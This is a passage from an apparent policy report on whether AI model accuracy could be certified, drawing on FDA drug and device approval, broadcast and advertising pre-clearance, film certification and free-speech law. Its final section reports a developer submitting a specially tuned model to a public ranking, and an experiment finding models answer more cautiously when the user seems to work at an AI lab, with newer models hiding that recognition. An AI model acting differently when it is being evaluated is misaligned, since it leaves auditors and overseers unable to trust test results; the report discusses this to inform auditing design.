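Doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug off-label, meaning for a condition, dose or age group that the approval does not cover. In *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006) estimated that 21% of the use of 160 common drugs in 2001 was off-label. About three-quarters of that off-label use had little or no scientific support. So even when drugs are approved for stated uses, a large share of actual use falls outside them, although a trained doctor decides what to prescribe.

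Approval also comes before anyone can know about rare side effects. Suppose a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000. Even if all 760 people in the typical set of trials took it, there would be a 47% chance that none of them was harmed. If a million people then took the drug, it would harm about 1,000.

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. The median follow-up was almost 12 years. After approval, the agency or the manufacturers took 123 significant safety actions, which affected 71 of the drugs (32%). These were 61 new or stronger boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a US drug label), 59 public safety alerts and three withdrawals. The median time from approval to the first action was 4.2 years.

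Only three of the 222 drugs were withdrawn, which suggests that the trials rarely let through a drug that should not have been on the market. Most of what the trials missed was information doctors needed to use a drug safely. The FDA could add this information because it kept collecting reports and had the power to change the label.

### Devices and their predecessors

The FDA demands less evidence for most medical devices than for drugs. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes three classes of device. Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, are low risk. Class II devices, such as infusion pumps, are moderate risk. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, are high risk and normally need premarket approval based on clinical evidence.

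Most Class II devices reach the market through a 510(k) notification, in which the maker has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and performance to one already legally on sale. The intended use is the purpose for which the maker offers the device, and the FDA judges the device against that purpose. A novel device of low or moderate risk has no predecessor to match, so its maker can request a "De Novo" classification instead.

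By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI, most through the 510(k) pathway and many for reading medical images. This pathway often requires no clinical trial, so an AI device with FDA clearance may have faced a much easier test than a new drug.

UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, shows how the comparison works. The patient's doctor enters a treatment plan, including target blood sugar levels and maximum doses. The patient reports readings and symptoms by voice or text, and the app replies with instructions based on the plan. The FDA (2025) compared the app with d-Nav, an earlier insulin calculator that has the same intended use but no voice or chat interface. The agency cleared UpDoc on 23 December 2025, 85 days after receiving the application. UpDoc's legal category is "predictive pulmonary-function value calculator", an old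 class for software that calculates how well a person's lungs should perform.

FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc lists clinical studies as "not applicable". The company submitted software tests and studies of whether patients and doctors could use the app without dangerous mistakes. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an analysis by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, does trace the product to a randomised trial at Stanford of voice-based insulin management, though.

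UpDoc could take this route because a deterministic algorithm, rather than its chat interface, calculates the dose within the doctor's limits. Such an algorithm always gives the same output for the same input. As a strict form of abstention, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention if they report a symptom that the plan doesn't cover.

Innolitics suggests that the main risk is now that a language model extracts the wrong facts from the conversation, rather than that it invents a dose. If a patient says "one-eighteen" and the software records 180, the algorithm will calculate the insulin dose correctly, but for the wrong blood sugar level.

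### Approving changes in advance

Device law is designed for products that stay largely the same after clearance, and a significant change normally requires a new submission. This suits hip implants better than software, so in 2022 Congress authorised predetermined change control plans. In the plan, a maker lists the changes it expects to make and explains how it will test them, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The maker can then make those changes without applying again.

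The decision summary for UpDoc includes such a plan. It announces six categories of change but lists five:

| Category | Examples of permitted changes |
|---|---|
| Default values and definitions | Target blood sugar range; number of readings in an average; maximum configurable dose; which symptoms the system recognises |
| Insulin products | Newly approved insulins; dosing ranges that follow updated clinical guidelines |
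| Dosing features | Corrections before meals; sliding scales, which tie the dose to the current reading |
| User interface | Spanish or Mandarin; new layouts, colours and icons |
| Data input | Readings from Apple's health software or a new glucose monitor; voice commands |

Before UpDoc releases any of these changes, the software must pass automated tests of its separate parts, how they work together, and whether older functions still work. Clinical experts review the change, engineers check compatibility, and, where the risk justifies it, the company studies how people use the new version. Imported readings must match manually entered ones exactly, and the software may make no errors in converting units. No change may alter the core clinical decision-making, and the dosing logic must remain deterministic.

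The company must also tell users what has changed, through summaries in the app, revised instructions and training material for doctors. It must keep records that an auditor can follow. If it departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety, it cannot legally sell the altered device without a new clearance.

A plan like this specifies when a developer has to apply again, which India's advisory did not address and China's standard leaves largely to the provider. It works because the company could describe the changes in advance and a program can check the results. Nobody could require a general chatbot to pass 100% of its tests on open questions. The plan also treats a new language as a change to the interface. That is reasonable for a fixed menu of instructions, but a language model may be less accurate at interpreting what patients say in Mandarin than in English. The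 published categories of change do not include replacing the language model, which is the update chatbot companies make most often.

### The FDA and generative AI

In November 2024 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee held its first meeting, on generative AI in medical devices. According to a news report reposted by Awesome Capital (2024), the members did not vote but gave advice on testing before sale, risk management and monitoring after sale. A second meeting, in November 2025, covered digital mental health devices. MedTech Dive reports that Carnegie Mellon researcher William Agnew said at that meeting that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

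In early 2026 the FDA issued final guidance on cybersecurity and revised its guidance on wellness products and on software that supports doctors' decisions. The Congressional Research Service calls the revisions somewhat deregulatory. The FDA was still working on guidance for generative AI that autumn.

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. It concedes that a generative device may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test, and suggests assessing "competency", an idea it says was inspired by how physicians are trained and evaluated.

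*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the two stages. In benchmarking, the device answers standard sets of questions on clinical knowledge, analysis and safe behaviour, much as a doctor would in a medical exam. Clinical confirmation is closer to supervised practice. The maker might run the device on past patients' records, have actors play patients, or let it work alongside doctors without affecting anyone's care. This second stage is essential because the models in Bean and colleagues' experiment did well on written cases but were little help to the people who consulted them.

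The paper also proposes scaling the evidence to the risk. Risk would depend on how much harm a wrong output could do and how independently the device acts, from offering information to acting without supervision. An app that explains what cholesterol is would need much less evidence than one that orders medication. This is a better basis for a pass mark than any single error rate, but it doesn't determine what the pass mark should be. Lenz objects that the FDA does not discuss how makers should work out their acceptance criteria for products whose outputs vary, and thinks it should have addressed that question first.

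The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has offered this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. Another idea is for the developer of a model used in someone else's device to voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about the model, much as the maker of a gel capsule can disclose its ingredients to the agency without revealing them to the drug company.

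The paper drew hundreds of comments, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two measures of risk but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay useful tools and discourage investment.

### Whether any language model has clearance

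On 25 June 2026, UpDoc announced that its app was the first FDA-cleared medical software to use language models that talk to patients. Some months later, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI.

Both statements may be defensible. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* explains that UpDoc's language model handles the conversation while the locked algorithm sets the dose, so officials may not count the regulated function as generative. The public record can't settle the matter. Innolitics points out that the FDA's documents on UpDoc identify no language model, and the agency's public list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, does not yet mark the devices that contain one.

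Two radiology products suggest how far FDA clearance of AI currently extends. In September 2026 the FDA cleared a chest X-ray tool from DeepHealth. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes the tool as built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. It marks the location of suspected abnormalities, so a tester can compare its marks with those of expert radiologists. Harrison.ai's software drafts the whole written report. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a company announcement from late November, reports that the FDA has put the software in its Breakthrough programme for promising devices but has not cleared it. By the company's count, only 16% of devices with the Breakthrough designation have been authorised for sale.

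Some generative devices can reach patients without authorisation. The FDA's TEMPO pilot exempts selected companies from premarket requirements while they collect data from real use. The FDA planned to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone through an AI voice agent.

### Proposals for an FDA for AI

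In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt made the best-known early proposal for requiring approval of some algorithms before sale. He argued that lawsuits after the fact would work poorly for complex algorithms because their failures are hard to predict and to trace to a responsible person. A new federal agency would classify algorithms and set standards for them, but only certain complex and dangerous ones would need its approval. Their makers would have to prove that the algorithms were safe and effective for their intended use, and show that they themselves had taken steps to prevent harmful misuse.

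The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, applied the idea to foundation models in *Safe before sale* (2023). It proposed checks throughout a model's life. Developers would need approval at set points and would bear the burden of proof. Industry fees would fund the regulator, which would examine safety evidence directly. The fees would remedy the shortage of skill and money that Guha and colleagues found in US agencies, but a regulator that depends on them may become reluctant to upset the companies that pay them.

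*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), published by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, emphasised the information that drug approval produces. Drug companies run expensive trials because they can't sell a drug without them, and doctors learn things from the results that the companies would otherwise have had little reason to find out. AI developers can currently sell a model without finding out how often it misleads people. That is a good argument for compulsory testing, but a legislature could require tests without making permission to sell depend on the results.

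Opponents object to the cost, the delay and the harm to competition. OpenAI or Google could afford a $19 million trial, but it would ruin many start-ups, so licensing could protect the largest companies from rivals. Peltzman's argument about missing drugs also applies to delayed models. Others think the comparison is wrong. The Congressional Research Service mentions a suggestion to regulate generative devices more like health care providers, who are licensed to exercise judgement within a profession, than like devices.

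### Where the analogy holds

The FDA can inspect a factory to check that tablets made in June contain the same substance as tablets made in March. A developer can similarly freeze a version of a model, so a certifier could know exactly what it had tested. But people want a chatbot's instructions and search results to change, and a frozen chatbot without web search would soon be out of date.

A greater difficulty is that drugs are approved for a stated use, and a general chatbot has none. A fifth of drug use may be off-label, but if a chatbot's maker stated one narrow use, almost everything people did with it would be off-label, with no doctor involved. Basing regulation on intended use also lets companies avoid it through how they describe their products. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots fall outside the FDA's purview, though people use them for medical questions, and that the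 glucose sensor company Dexcom added a generative feature in 2024 as wellness advice, without a submission. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted in the same article, says most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space."

Drug researchers can measure deaths, strokes or tumour size. When they measure something easier instead, they can badly misjudge a drug. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, assuming this would save lives, until a large trial found that two of the drugs increased deaths. A score on a factual test is a similarly indirect measure. It shows whether the model answers correctly, while a health ministry wants to know whether patients make better decisions.

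A randomised trial could give some people a chatbot, leave others to their usual sources, as Bean and colleagues did, and compare what the two groups concluded. Each trial could cover only one use, such as deciding whether to see a doctor. It would also change the standard from the accuracy of the chatbot to the accuracy of its users' conclusions. A chatbot that was wrong 5% of the time could pass if people's usual sources misled them more often, and a more accurate one could fail if users trusted it so much that they stopped checking its answers. But the developer might withdraw the model before the trial ended. The three models in Bean and colleagues' experiment were already old when the results appeared.

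Regulators rely heavily on incident reports to monitor a drug's safety after approval. The 1962 law required manufacturers to keep records of adverse events and report them promptly to the FDA. A patient who collapses after taking a pill usually sees a doctor, who may suspect the pill, but someone who gets a wrong date or a bad summary of a lease from an AI model may never notice the error and has no obvious place to report it. AI companies have an advantage over drug companies because they often hold records of conversations and can search them for errors. A regulator could require them to check a random sample every month, which would reveal far more errors than waiting for complaints. But no company has records of conversations with models that people download and run on their own computers.

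## Clearing broadcasts, films and advertisements in advance

News bulletins, films and advertisements contain statements, as a chatbot's answers do, so the rules for them are in one respect a closer precedent for certifying those answers than the rules for drugs. Regulators mostly deal with errors in broadcast news after it airs. They approve some advertisements and films in advance, which is possible because an examiner can watch a finished item from beginning to end.

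### Broadcast news

Baxter (2023), a director at the British communications regulator Ofcom, explains that the Communications Act 2003 requires Ofcom to set standards so that television and radio broadcasters report news "with due accuracy". Ofcom's broadcasting code (2019) uses the same phrase and says broadcasters should normally be quick to acknowledge and correct significant mistakes on air. Accuracy is "due" if it suits the subject and the type of programme. Ofcom would hardly be concerned if a local station got the opening time of a village fair wrong, but it would be if the station named the wrong man as a murder suspect. The rule sets no maximum error rate and takes into account that newsrooms will make mistakes.

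Ofcom doesn't see bulletins before transmission. Its *Procedures for handling complaints, investigations and sanctions* (2016) covers complaints from the public and investigations that Ofcom starts itself. Staff first decide whether a complaint points to a possible breach of its code. If it does, they study the recording, ask the broadcaster to respond and publish a decision. For a serious breach, Ofcom can fine the broadcaster or take away its licence.

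Very few complaints get that far. In 2025/26, Ofcom closed 65,968 complaints covering 8,544 cases, completed 25 investigations and found 14 breaches, according to its annual report. A year earlier, it completed 57 investigations and found 33 breaches. Ofcom finds a breach in more than half of its investigations, but in 2025/26 it found only about one for every 600 cases. The totals include breaches of every broadcasting rule, so the number for inaccuracy alone must be lower. They are also a poor guide to how accurate the news is, because people complain mainly about programmes that annoyed them.

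This system suits broadcasting because many people see the same bulletin. Any of them can complain, and a correction on the next day's programme reaches much the same audience. A chatbot's wrong answer usually reaches only one person.

The American policy is much narrower. Since 1969 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio and television stations, has prohibited the deliberate falsification of news about significant events. Honest mistakes don't violate the policy, and a complainant needs evidence from outside the broadcast. The FCC's *Broadcast Journalism Complaints* gives the example of testimony from insiders, especially about orders from management to falsify the news. Protect Democracy's *The FCC's News Distortion Policy should be rescinded* counts only eight findings against broadcasters between 1969 and 2019. A hallucination would almost never break a rule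 like this, because nobody at the developer decides to give a particular user a false answer.

Even this policy has caused a constitutional dispute. In January 2025 the FCC revived a complaint about CBS's editing of an interview with Kamala Harris. In a filing on the case, the National Association of Broadcasters (2025) argued that Congress had never authorised the policy and that it "almost certainly violates the First Amendment". Former FCC officials from both parties then asked the agency to repeal it. TechFreedom's *Petition for Special Relief* (2025) argues on their behalf that the government has no business correcting the balance of private expression, and that the Constitution protects even false speech. The Desk (2026) reports that an FCC bureau dismissed the petition in June 2026 because it took the wrong procedural form, without ruling on these arguments. In a federal appeals court,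 the agency also defended its refusal to reconsider the policy, according to Cord Cutters News' *FCC Rejects Push to Eliminate Longstanding News Distortion Policy for Broadcasters*.

Protect Democracy worries most that stations avoid controversial stories for fear of an investigation, even if the FCC rarely finds against anyone. An accuracy certifier would have far more power than the FCC has in such cases, because it would not have to prove intent and could act before a model was released.

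### Television advertisements in Britain

A body called Clearcast checks advertisements for British broadcasters before they air. *Clearcast the clearance body for TV ads in the UK*, from the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), explains that Clearcast compares each advertisement with the broadcast advertising code, sometimes restricts when it may run, and defends it if someone complains to the ASA.

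Clearance runs alongside production, with the advertising agency submitting a script, then a rough cut, then the finished advertisement. An agency that wants to say a spray kills 99% of bacteria has to supply evidence for the claim, and Clearcast's *Clearance FAQs* advises sending that evidence early. Clearcast's *In-Depth Guide to Ad Clearance* recommends allowing two to three weeks for the whole process. Its *Service Levels (SLAs) for Clearing Ads* sets targets of commenting on 85% of scripts within three working days and approving or commenting on 95% of rough cuts and finished advertisements within two. Scripts that take longer tend to be complex, concern heavily regulated products or need an outside consultant.

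The results look good. ASA's *Consistency with Clearance Centres* reports that the authority upheld complaints in 15 of its 21 television rulings in 2025. That is 0.03% of the advertisements Clearcast saw in 2024, implying a total of about 50,000. The comparable figure in ASA's *Consistency with Clearance Centres* (2022) was 25 rulings, or 0.04%. These percentages understate the errors, since the ASA publishes rulings on only a few advertisements. But if Clearcast regularly approved bad advertisements, competitors would have good reason to complain.

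In 2025, the ASA and Clearcast disagreed most often over whether an advertisement was misleading, and less often over the evidence, harm or offence. Two expert bodies that apply the same code to the same advertisement can therefore differ on whether it misleads, and an accuracy certifier would have to expect similar disputes over a model's summaries and advice.

Clearcast can check the evidence for an advertisement's claims because there are only a few of them, which the advertiser chooses weeks before it airs and doesn't change afterwards. A chatbot's developer can't submit evidence for claims the model hasn't made yet.

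### Films in India

India's Central Board of Film Certification decides who may watch a film. A U certificate admits everyone, UA calls for parental guidance and A is for adults. The board can also ask for cuts or refuse a certificate.

*CBFC speeds up film certification; average approval time cut to 22 days* reports that the board certified 71,963 films of all lengths in the five years to March 2025, including 15,444 in the final year. The board required cuts or other changes in 11,064 (15%) and refused only three. Yearly figures in Mangalorean's *CBFC certified 71,963 films in five years* show that the number of films with cuts doubled from 1,475 to 3,033. Most of that rise came from growth in the number of films, since the share with cuts rose only from 18% to 20%.

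The rules allow the board 48 working days. Government replies to parliament in early 2026 gave averages of 18 and 22 days for feature films and three days for short films. A producer with a fixed opening date cannot rely on an average. The makers of *Jana Nayagan*, starring the Tamil actor Vijay, had planned to release it on 9 January 2026. Asianet Newsable's *Online system cuts film certification time to 18 days* reports that one judge ordered the board to certify the film, that the Madras High Court set this order aside on 27 January, and that the Supreme Court declined to intervene.

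The board doesn't check facts. Its grounds for cuts include national security, public order, decency, defamation and incitement to crime. A film that dated the Battle of Plassey to 1857 instead of 1757 could get a U certificate without any changes. Film certification is therefore a precedent for the procedures of advance approval, such as deadlines and appeals, but not for judging accuracy.

### India's certificate for every advertisement

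In June 2024, three months after the dispute over AI models, India began requiring a certificate for every new advertisement in any medium. This requirement is the closest recent test of a blanket certificate of truthfulness.

The certificate came out of a lawsuit that the Indian Medical Association filed in 2022 over advertisements in which Patanjali Ayurved, a maker of traditional remedies, claimed to cure diseases. In April 2024 the judges widened the case to cover misleading advertisements by other companies, and found that the authorities had done little about them. According to the Supreme Court of India's *Indian Medical Association & Anr. versus Union of India & Ors* (2024), the information ministry had received 1,645 complaints about television channels since 2018, had responded to 566, and had no data on whether anyone had fixed the problems. The consumer protection authority had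 issued 163 notices over misleading advertisements in almost four years, and 105 were still open.

On 7 May 2024, to fill what it called a "vacuum", the Court ordered advertisers to upload a self-declaration to a government portal and give proof to the publisher or broadcaster before any advertisement appeared in print, on air or online. The Court based the declaration on the advertising code for cable television, most of which concerns morality, national symbols and products such as tobacco. Only one of the clauses it quoted deals with truth, and that clause bars advertisers from implying that a product has a "special or miraculous" property that would be hard to prove. The ministry's version was broader. Campaign India (2024) reports that it required advertisers to affirm that they followed all relevant guidelines and made no misleading claims.

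This was only a supplier's declaration, and the Court didn't order any official to examine the advertisers' claims. Companies still struggled with it, even though it was far easier to get than an accuracy certificate for an AI model would be.

The portals opened on 4 June, and the self-declaration duty began on 18 June. Between those dates, Kataria (2024) sent the ministry *Urgent Request to Postpone Implementation of Self-Declaration Process for Advertisements* on behalf of the Indian Society of Advertisers. A typical advertisement had three or four versions of different lengths in about seven languages, so it would need 21 to 28 certificates. At one to two minutes each, the uploads would take between 21 minutes and almost an hour. The portal often froze and limited files to 1 MB, while even shortened videos exceeded 70 MB. Advertisers also feared that rivals could look up campaigns for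 products they hadn't launched yet.

The society asked how large a change to an advertisement calls for a new certificate, how long a certificate lasts, and what happens if the ministry rejects an upload. These questions would apply almost word for word to AI models. Banks asked whether they had to declare an advertisement again each time an interest rate changed, because they sometimes learned of a change only hours before publication. Other companies ran campaigns in which software or staff made hundreds of advertisements in real time, so there was no finished item to upload beforehand. The scheme had no workable way to handle these campaigns, which are more like a chatbot than any other kind of advertising is.

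Advertisers uploaded about 6,700 certificates at the start. Around 20% were tests or dummies, according to Nagar's (2024) *Advertisers start compliance with ‘self-declaration certificate’ norm, more than 6K entries uploaded*. The total soon passed 10,000, but advertisers told the trade publication Storyboard18 that they were running far fewer advertisements, mainly because of the paperwork and slow portals (*Despite 10K ‘self-declaration certificates’ uploaded, it’s not ‘business as usual’ for advertisers*).

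On 25 June the ministry met advertisers, Google, Meta and others. *MIB advisory on SDC* (Nagar, 2024) reports that the resulting advisory, issued on 3 July, narrowed the requirement to food and health. Companies in those sectors would file one declaration a year instead of one for each advertisement. The broader requirement had lasted 15 days, about as long as the permission clause for AI models.

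Six days later the Supreme Court of India said it had not meant to "make the industry suffer without reason" and told the ministry to hold more meetings. The ministry asked for a single portal, according to Storyboard18's *MIB continues its efforts to streamline 'self-declaration certificate' mechanism*, but there were still two 17 months later.

It remained unclear how the rules would be enforced. When a member of parliament asked whether the government had a plan for a high volume of violations, the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting's *Self Declaration Certification for Advertisement* (2024) described the portals and the July advisory but no such plan. Another member asked what would happen to advertisers who kept misleading people after filing. The ministry's *Government Directive and Advisory on Advertisements* (2024) refers to the consumer authority and its 2022 guidelines, which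 the Court had found too weak to rely on.

By 25 July 2025 companies had filed 162,157 declarations. Nagar (2025), in *Govt reveals over 1.6 lakh self-declaration filings for ads*, notes that the government did not say how many advertisements were published or how many violations there were, so nobody can calculate how many companies complied. The article links to a report that the scheme had cut misleading food and health advertisements by 30%, but the minister's figures can't be used to check this.

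The Supreme Court of India closed the case on 11 August 2025. Its final order, *Indian Medical Association vs Union Of India* (2025), doesn't renew, cancel or discuss the self-declaration. The government still described the scheme as running that December.

The same order ended a stricter scheme. Under Rule 170 of India's drug rules, makers of traditional medicines had to apply for approval of each advertisement, pay 1,000 rupees, and submit evidence that the product was safe and effective. A state official then had 30 days to decide. The official could reject a misleading or exaggerated claim but had to record the reasons, and the decision could be appealed. This scheme came much closer to certifying accuracy, though only for one narrow class of product. But in July 2024 the Court learned that only Jharkhand, Goa, Delhi, Odisha and West Bengal were approving advertisements in advance. The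 government had already repealed the rule that month. The Court suspended the repeal in August, and the final order lifted the suspension.

After-the-fact enforcement in India isn't vigorous either. MediaNews4U's *Over 140 TV Code Violations Addressed in Five Years, Government Tells Parliament* (2026) reports 144 cases against private television channels between 2021 and 2025, with outcomes ranging from warnings and on-screen apologies to, rarely, a suspension. The Court had good reason to think that complaints alone weren't working. Its remedy produced many files, but there is no public evidence yet that the advertisements became more truthful.

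### Finished items and answers on request

The next table compares these volumes with that of the service in the earlier example, which gives a billion answers a day, or about 11,600 a second.

| Scheme | Items | Time the service takes to give as many answers |
|---|---|---|
| Indian film certification | 15,444 films in 2024-25 | 1.3 seconds |
| Clearcast | About 50,000 advertisements a year | 4.3 seconds |
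| India's advertising declarations | 162,157 in about 13 months | 14 seconds |

If an examiner could check each answer in one minute, a day's output would need about 2 million people working eight-hour shifts.

A regulator could avoid this by certifying models, because there are far fewer models than advertisements. China's list has 1,245 filed services, about as many items as Clearcast handles in nine days. But a certifier would approve a model before it composed the answers the public will see, whereas Clearcast examines the advertisement itself. Certifying a model is more like licensing a newspaper based on its past issues, and American courts have been especially hostile to that kind of control.

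### Prior restraint in American law

A prior restraint is a legal bar on expression before publication, rather than a penalty afterwards. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that let judges shut a newspaper as a nuisance for publishing malicious or defamatory articles. A publisher could avoid this by proving that the articles were true and published with good motives. The Court thought this defense made the law worse, because a legislature could then require any newspaper to prove its truthfulness to an official or close. If a generative AI model's answers count as speech, a rule that kept the model off the market until its developer had proved it accurate would look very similar.

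The Court does allow some advance approval. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to Maryland's censors, who conceded that they would have passed it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Court overturned his conviction because the procedure took too long and made it too hard to reach a judge. It required three safeguards:

1. The censor, not the exhibitor, must go to court and must prove that the law doesn't protect the film.
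2. The censor must either approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed time, and any ban before a judge rules can only be brief.
3. The court must decide quickly.

An accuracy mandate would break the first of these almost by definition, because its purpose is to make the developer prove something. Shifting the burden of proof to the regulator wouldn't be enough to save it, because the First Amendment protects many false statements, though not the obscenity that Maryland's censors were looking for. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, in the case of a local official who had falsely claimed the Medal of Honor. The government can punish fraud, defamation and false advertising, but each of these requires more than a false statement. A regulator who proved in court that a model gets 3% of dates wrong would not have shown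 that any of those answers was unprotected.

American courts have allowed more control over broadcasters, partly because stations use a limited number of frequencies that the government assigns. There is no comparable limit on the number of chatbots.

### Compulsory warnings and published error rates

Making a company say something is easier to defend than stopping it from speaking. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state could require advertisers to add purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services, if the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

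The exception has limits. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court ruled against California's compulsory notices for pregnancy centres. One notice had to appear in advertisements in as many as 13 languages, and the state had shown only a hypothetical need for it. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of another California law, which made social networks report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The judges thought this requirement forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects.

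Under these cases, a requirement to publish the share of short factual questions that a model got wrong, along with the method, would have a fair chance of being upheld, and a much better chance than a requirement to publish how often the model spreads "misinformation." A requirement to display a general warning falls somewhere between the two. Governor Hochul cited a possible conflict with free-speech protections when she vetoed a New York bill that would have required one.

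### Advance approval under India's Constitution

Article 19 of India's Constitution guarantees citizens freedom of speech but allows reasonable restrictions for listed purposes. The Supreme Court applied this article to film censorship in *K. A. Abbas v. Union of India* (1970). Khwaja Ahmad Abbas had made a short documentary contrasting the lives of rich and poor in four cities, and the censors wanted him to remove scenes of a red-light district before they would let children see it. The Court upheld censoring films before release, reasoning that films stir emotions more deeply than other art. It also insisted on time limits and on an appeal to someone other than the government, neither of which India's AI advisory of March 2024 included.

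A government that wanted to approve chatbots before release could argue that they, too, affect people unusually strongly, because some users confide in them. Developers would answer that a chatbot mostly produces text, and cite a 1950 case in which the Court struck down an order to censor a Delhi newspaper before publication.

The list of purposes is a larger obstacle because it doesn't include accuracy. It includes the security of the state, public order, decency, defamation and contempt of court, much like the film board's grounds for cuts. In September 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down a rule that let a government unit label online statements about the government's business as fake, false or misleading. Platforms that left labelled statements up would have risked losing their safe harbour. A certifier that judged the accuracy of a model's answers about government policy would face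 much the same objection. But India's Supreme Court held in 1995 that Article 19 protects advertising, though not deceptive advertisements. The self-declaration therefore had a firmer constitutional basis than a certificate for chatbots would have.

Only citizens can claim this freedom. A foreign developer would probably have to rely on its Indian users' right to receive information.

### Whether a model's output is speech

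These limits matter only if a model's answers count as speech, and American courts have not settled whether they do. The best-known ruling is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had had long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, killed himself in 2024. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words.

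In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. The company had not persuaded her that words strung together by a language model should qualify. She allowed the product defect claims to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so her ruling remains one trial judge's preliminary view.

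Another trial court treated a chatbot's answer much like any other publication. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation because ChatGPT's answer to a journalist included a false claim that he had been accused of embezzlement. He lost in a Georgia state court in May 2025. The judge found that the journalist could not reasonably have taken the answer as fact, partly because ChatGPT carried warnings that it makes mistakes. The decision gives developers a reason to keep such warnings even if no law requires them, and makes it harder for people to recover damages for false claims a model generates about them.

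People who use AI to express themselves have a stronger free-speech claim. In 2024, a federal judge in *Kohls v. Bonta* blocked a California law against deceptive election deepfakes at the request of a man who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris. The man was plainly the speaker in that case, since he had used AI as a tool to make the video.

Scholars disagree about whether the Constitution protects a model's ordinary answers to users' questions. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the Constitution protects most answers, because developers shape a model's output and users have a right to read it. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), Peter Salib replied that an answer isn't any person's communication, because developers don't know what a model will produce and often disagree with it.

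Salib considers a model a product and thinks certifying it is no more censorship than inspecting a lift. Officials already approve some conversational software. The FDA cleared UpDoc, which tells patients how much insulin to take, and few people, if any, regard that as an attack on free speech. Developers that sell their chatbots as tools for work also encourage the comparison with other products.

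American courts have faced this question in product liability cases about printed matter. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were ideas, not a product, so the publisher had no duty to check them. It distinguished earlier cases in which courts had treated faulty aeronautical charts as defective products because pilots use them like a compass. By that reasoning, a general chatbot would be a product when it gives a pilot landing data but not when it explains the causes of the First World War.

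The product view is strongest where an answer works as an instruction and the right answer isn't in dispute, as with a drug dose. It is weaker as a defence of a blanket mandate. A lift inspector doesn't have to judge speech, but an examiner can't mark a chatbot's account of a war, an election or a minister's record without an official answer to compare it with. If a failing mark kept the model off the market, the government would be deciding which accounts the public could get from it, even if the law called the model a product.

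## Testers, updates and narrower forms of certification

An accuracy rule needs someone to test models and refuse to certify those that fail. A legislature could give this job to a government body, to accredited firms that developers pay, or to the developers themselves. Paid certifiers of medical devices and self-checking by aircraft manufacturers have each been involved in a well-known disaster.

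### Breast implants and the 737 MAX

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its paperwork. About 300,000 women had received its implants by 2010, when French inspectors discovered the fraud. EU law had required PIP to hire an approved private certifier, and PIP chose the German company TÜV Rheinland. TÜV reviewed the implants' design file and the factory's quality system. But it announced its visits, which gave staff time to hide the industrial silicone, and it didn't test finished implants.

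The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that, under the rules of the time, medical device certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine devices unless they had evidence that something was wrong. A Paris appeal court still found the certifier TÜV negligent in 2021. EU law now requires certifiers to carry out surprise audits of the manufacturers whose devices they certify at least once every five years.

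TÜV had certified the product described in the documents, but patients received a different one. The same could happen with AI models, because a developer can choose which version an examiner tests. In April 2025 Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a popular public ranking, where it came second. The version that people could download ranked much lower.

A certifier could guard against this by buying ordinary accounts and testing without notice, though the model might still behave differently for an examiner. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which the research lab Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. The written reasoning of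 older models sometimes showed that they had recognised the person. This no longer happens with newer models, which makes the behaviour harder to spot.

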